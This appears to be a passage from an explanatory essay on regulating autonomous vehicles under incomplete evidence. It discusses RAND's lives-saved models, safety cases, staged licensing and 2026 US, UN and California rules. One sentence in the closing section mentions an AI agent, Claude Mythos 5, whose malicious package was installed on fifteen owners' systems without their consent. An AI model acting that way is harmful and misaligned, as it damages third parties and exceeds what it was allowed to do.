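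## Approving a system on incomplete evidence

Some evidence about an autonomous system comes only from using it, so regulators and buyers have to make their decisions before they have that evidence. Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot studies, in which a limited number of cars operate under controlled conditions, and adaptive regulation, meaning rules designed from the start to change as evidence comes in. For this to work, a regulator has to settle in advance which data operators must hand over, who will examine the data, and what results will loosen or tighten a permit. Otherwise it will make those decisions after a crash, under pressure from the company and the public.

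### The cost of waiting

Delaying approval can also lead to deaths. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *The Enemy of Good*, compared a policy that allows the sale of driverless cars once they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with policies that require them to be 75 or 90 per cent safer. Their model estimates road deaths from how far people travel, what share of the miles driverless cars cover, and how safe human drivers and driverless cars are. They ran it on 500 sets of assumptions about how these would change.

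In one example from RAND, self-driving cars that are 10 per cent safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020. They are about 90 per cent safer by 2035 and cover 80 per cent of American miles by 2060. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. If regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect, people adopt them faster, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070. Early release saved more lives in the long term in all 500 of RAND's scenarios, and in the short term in most of them.

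A rough calculation suggests that most of the advantage of early release comes from starting adoption 20 years sooner. The lives saved in a year are D × s × A, where D is the number of deaths without driverless cars, s is their share of the miles and A is their improvement over human drivers. If D stays at 37,000, roughly the 2016 figure, and s and A rise in straight lines until they level off, early release saves about 780,000 lives by 2070 and late release about 400,000. Both totals are lower than RAND's, partly because travel and deaths grow in RAND's example, but the ratio is almost the same. Only 7 per cent of the early-release total comes from the years before 2035, when the cars are still improving.

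The result therefore depends on how much the cars need public use to improve. If developers could make them 90 per cent safer by 2035 through simulation and supervised driving, and released them then, waiting would lead to about 240,000 extra deaths instead of 380,000. Kalra also acknowledged that a backlash after a crash might halt the industry. If a crash in 2023 kept the cars off the road until 2043, the early policy would save only about 325,000 lives, fewer than the late one. Kalra thought the right threshold was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect.

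A more basic problem is that regulators could not enforce the 10 per cent threshold. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, demonstrating a 10 per cent reduction in the death rate would take about 51 billion miles of driving.

Supporters of early release can reply that a mistake does limited damage while few of the cars are on the road. If the cars covered 2 per cent of American miles and turned out to be 10 per cent more dangerous than human drivers, they would cause about 74 extra deaths a year. They would drive about 60 billion miles in that year, enough for regulators to discover the problem. This is a good argument for a small, closely watched release, but a weaker one for unrestricted sales.

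Adoption has been far slower than in RAND's early-release example. All of Waymo's driverless miles up to June 2026 total less than 0.01 per cent of the miles driven in the United States in one year. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a company developing driverless vehicles, and stated that neither he nor his companies had influenced the work.

### A safety case for a shuttle

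A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Suppose a hospital wants a driverless shuttle to carry visitors from the station at 7 m/s (25 km/h). The operator claims that the shuttle will hit a pedestrian at most once in ten years, and supports the claim with five kinds of evidence.

| Kind of evidence | What the operator claims | Support | Main doubt |
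|---|---|---|---|
| Design analysis | The shuttle can stop within 10 metres on a wet road | The braking formula gives 9.7 metres with a half-second delay | Ice or worn brakes |
| Proof | A monitor orders full braking if the scanner reports anything within 12 metres | Formal verification of the monitor | The scanner may report nothing |
| Simulation | The shuttle slows down wherever someone could step out close in front | A million simulated trips along the route | Real pedestrians may be less predictable |
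| Road tests | The scanner detects people in the shuttle's path | 3,000 encounters with an attendant on board and no misses | Too few encounters |
| Monitoring in use | The operator will notice if an earlier claim stops being true | Records of late detections and hard braking, with a rule for suspending the service | Someone has to read the records |

The road tests are the weak point. At 95 per cent confidence, 3,000 encounters without a miss rule out only a miss rate above one in 1,000. If the shuttle has to brake for five people a day, it could still hit nearly two a year. Supporting the operator's claim would take about 55,000 encounters without a miss, or 30 years of driving for one shuttle.

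Proving more about the monitor would not help. The operator could add a different kind of sensor, though someone would then have to show that the two sensors rarely fail together. The operator could also cut the shuttle's speed to a walking pace and claim only that it will rarely injure anyone seriously, which the evidence comes much closer to supporting.

UL 4600, a 2020 standard for evaluating autonomous products, calls for this kind of argument from developers. Koopman was one of its main authors. The standard lists subjects that a safety case must address, and calls for independent assessment and for measurements that continue after release. It does not prescribe particular road tests or set an acceptable failure rate, so it can be used for very different machines, but this leaves the developer and the assessor to decide how much evidence is enough.

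A committee of the US National Research Council had already argued for this approach in *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007). It concluded that testing alone is rarely enough for software that must be highly dependable, and that following a prescribed development process does not establish dependability either. It wanted developers to state exactly what they claim about a system, including their assumptions about its surroundings, and to back those claims with evidence that outsiders can check.

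### How a safety case can hide weak evidence

In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but the official review, led by Charles Haddon-Cave and published in 2009, found that the safety case had missed the main dangers. The people preparing it had assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway, and had treated the work as paperwork.

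Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. A long argument can also seem stronger than it is. If a case depends on ten independent claims, and a reviewer is 95 per cent sure of each, the chance that all ten are true is about 60 per cent.

Independent reviewers can help, especially if their job is to find reasons the system might be unsafe. It also helps if the case makes predictions that could turn out wrong. If the shuttle's operator predicts two hard stops a week and records ten, at least one assumption needs rechecking, even if the case seemed convincing.

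### Releasing a system in stages

Porter and colleagues propose a way to field military systems that are too dangerous to test live and too difficult to simulate credibly. They compare their approach to the training of medical residents, who start with less risky work under supervision. Developers train the system in all its skills, but commanders first use only the least risky one, while the system records what it would have done with the other skills.

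For example, an armed robot might begin by carrying supplies between two depots while a soldier supervises it. When a car approaches, the robot records whether it would have treated the car as a threat, but takes no action. If its decisions are good over many such encounters, commanders can give it more tasks and supervise it less. The records are better evidence about single decisions than about long encounters, because the driver responds to what the robot actually did.

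An earlier proposal from the Institute for Defense Analyses, *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (2016), applies a similar idea to the permission itself. An authority licenses a system for particular uses and widens the licence as evidence accumulates, instead of certifying the system once for everything.

Such a scheme needs rules for moving between stages. Suppose a city lets a small fleet of driverless taxis drive 2 million miles, and will allow more cars only if the fleet has at most three injury crashes. Human drivers would have about 7.5 over that distance, by Waymo's benchmark. Taxis no safer than human drivers would have a 6 per cent chance of passing, and taxis 80 per cent safer would have a 93 per cent chance. But the rule barely tests the death rate, because human drivers would cause only about 0.02 deaths on average over the same distance.

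Each tenfold increase in driving lets the city check for harms about ten times rarer, so adding cars on the same streets is a reasonable next stage. Letting the taxis onto freeways or into snow is different, because their earlier miles provide little evidence of how they will behave there.

### What a human driving test assumes

Suppose a candidate drives 20 kilometres without a serious mistake in a British driving test, which lasts about 40 minutes. Treated only as a sample, the drive rules out no more than rates above about one serious mistake every 7 kilometres, which is far too low a standard for a licence. Most candidates also don't encounter snow, a burst tyre or a child running into the road during the test.

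Driving examiners can accept so little evidence because they already know a lot about people. Candidates have years of experience of how pedestrians behave, and they do not want to die. The test checks a few skills, and examiners rely on what they already know about people for the rest.

Even for people, passing a driving test is limited evidence of safe driving. New teenage drivers crash much more often than experienced ones, so many places restrict their driving late at night or with several passengers. A driverless car could pass the same test without any of the human abilities that make the test informative about a person. Its licence would also cover every car running the same software, so a lucky pass could put many unsafe cars on the road instead of one bad driver.

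### The rules in late 2026

The Department of Defense guidebook treats no single method as sufficient. It covers 29 methods and practices, including assurance cases, simulation, formal verification, adversarial testing and run-time monitors, and matches them to the problems they address. Like the licensing proposal, it recommends certifying systems for particular tasks, but it is guidance for test teams, not a directive.

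In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved two sets of rules for automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, show that their test environments are credible, and monitor their vehicles after release. The vehicles must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. The drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in use than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) page.

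This approach fits the limits of testing, but it is hard to use crash statistics to check whether a system meets the standard of a competent driver, because nobody knows how many miles competent drivers cover. Assessors will mostly have to judge what a competent driver would have done in particular situations.

Neither set of rules is automatically binding everywhere. One is a regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July and gave them six months to object, so it will not take effect before the end of January 2027, although UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month. It will fail if more than a fifth of the participating countries object. The other is a global technical regulation, which the United States supported. Each signatory still has to bring it into its own rules or give notice that it cannot,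 as NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains.

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and no federal standard yet covers how well a driverless car drives. *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), a review by the law firm Covington, describes a proposal to drop the brake pedal requirement for vehicles that no human will drive. These vehicles would still have to stop within the same distances, which can already be predicted from the laws of mechanics, but the standard does not test whether the software brakes at the right moment.

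NHTSA plans to address this with tests of driving competence. An agenda entry published by the Office of Management and Budget calls for tests that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable". Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wants manufacturers to know with certainty whether a vehicle passes. He also aims to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends.

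Fixed tests are fair to manufacturers and easy to enforce, and they would catch a car that cannot handle a school bus or a construction zone. But developers can tune a car to tests they know in advance, just as some driving programs have overfitted to a simulator. NHTSA could vary the details without warning, but manufacturers would then be less certain of passing.

The US Department of Transportation also promises competence standards in its September 2026 announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*. Holland & Knight (2026) point out that the strategy itself creates no binding obligations. In June, NHTSA had withdrawn a proposed voluntary oversight programme. According to Covington, industry comments suggested that few companies would join, while safety advocates thought a voluntary programme was too weak.

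For now, federal oversight depends heavily on what happens after release. NHTSA collects crash reports and can investigate or seek a recall. In May 2026, for example, it began investigating the driverless-car company Avride after crashes in Texas that involved changing lanes and responding to obstacles.

States have their own rules, and California's combine several of the methods described here. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that, after an earlier testing stage, manufacturers must complete 50,000 miles of driverless testing on public roads before deployment. They must also describe their safety case, which the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) reviews, with outside experts if necessary. Since July, police have been able to issue notices when driverless cars break traffic laws.

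The 50,000 miles are a weak test on their own. Human drivers would have about 0.19 injury crashes over that distance by Waymo's benchmark, and an 83 per cent chance of having none. Even a car ten times as dangerous would have a 15 per cent chance of having none. California therefore has to base its decision mainly on the safety case and other evidence.

California can also restrict a permit after granting it. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reported on 17 November 2026 that the DMV had barred Waymo's cars, which it called an "imminent hazard", from freeways after recent incidents. Waymo's crash comparisons leave out freeways, so its good record on city streets could not show whether the cars were safe on freeways. The ban is an example of adaptive regulation because the DMV reduced the cars' operational design domain in response to evidence from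 use.

### Who bears the risk

A city that allows driverless cars partly to learn how safe they are is running an experiment on everyone who uses its streets. Passengers choose to take part, but pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers do not. The woman killed in Tempe had not agreed to help test Uber's software. AI agents raise the same problem. The owners of the fifteen systems that installed Claude Mythos 5's malicious package had not agreed to take part in a hacking exercise.

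Researchers running a drug trial normally need each participant's informed consent and the approval of an ethics committee. Nobody could get consent to driverless cars from every pedestrian in a city, so governments decide on their behalf, as they do with learner drivers. This is reasonable if the people exposed to the risk have some influence over the decision, but they may have little. In August 2023, California's utilities commission let Waymo and Cruise expand their paid driverless services in San Francisco over the objections of city officials. Less than two months later, a Cruise taxi dragged a woman along a street there.

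Kalra and Groves count total lives saved, which leaves out who gains and who loses. Suppose early release kills 100 people who would otherwise have lived, but saves 1,000 others over the following decades. Release saves lives overall, but the 100 bore a risk mostly for other people's benefit. The objection is much weaker if the cars reduce the risk to every group from the first day. A regulator therefore has good reason to want more than a 10 per cent average improvement, since a larger margin makes it less likely that cyclists or children are worse off.

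According to the Department of Defense guidebook, removing the human operator shifts responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, developer and tester. Companies that learn from public use should at least share what they learn. In most cities with driverless cars other than Waymo's, people can't find out how large a risk they bear because mileage figures aren't available. Requiring companies to publish them would fix this at little cost.
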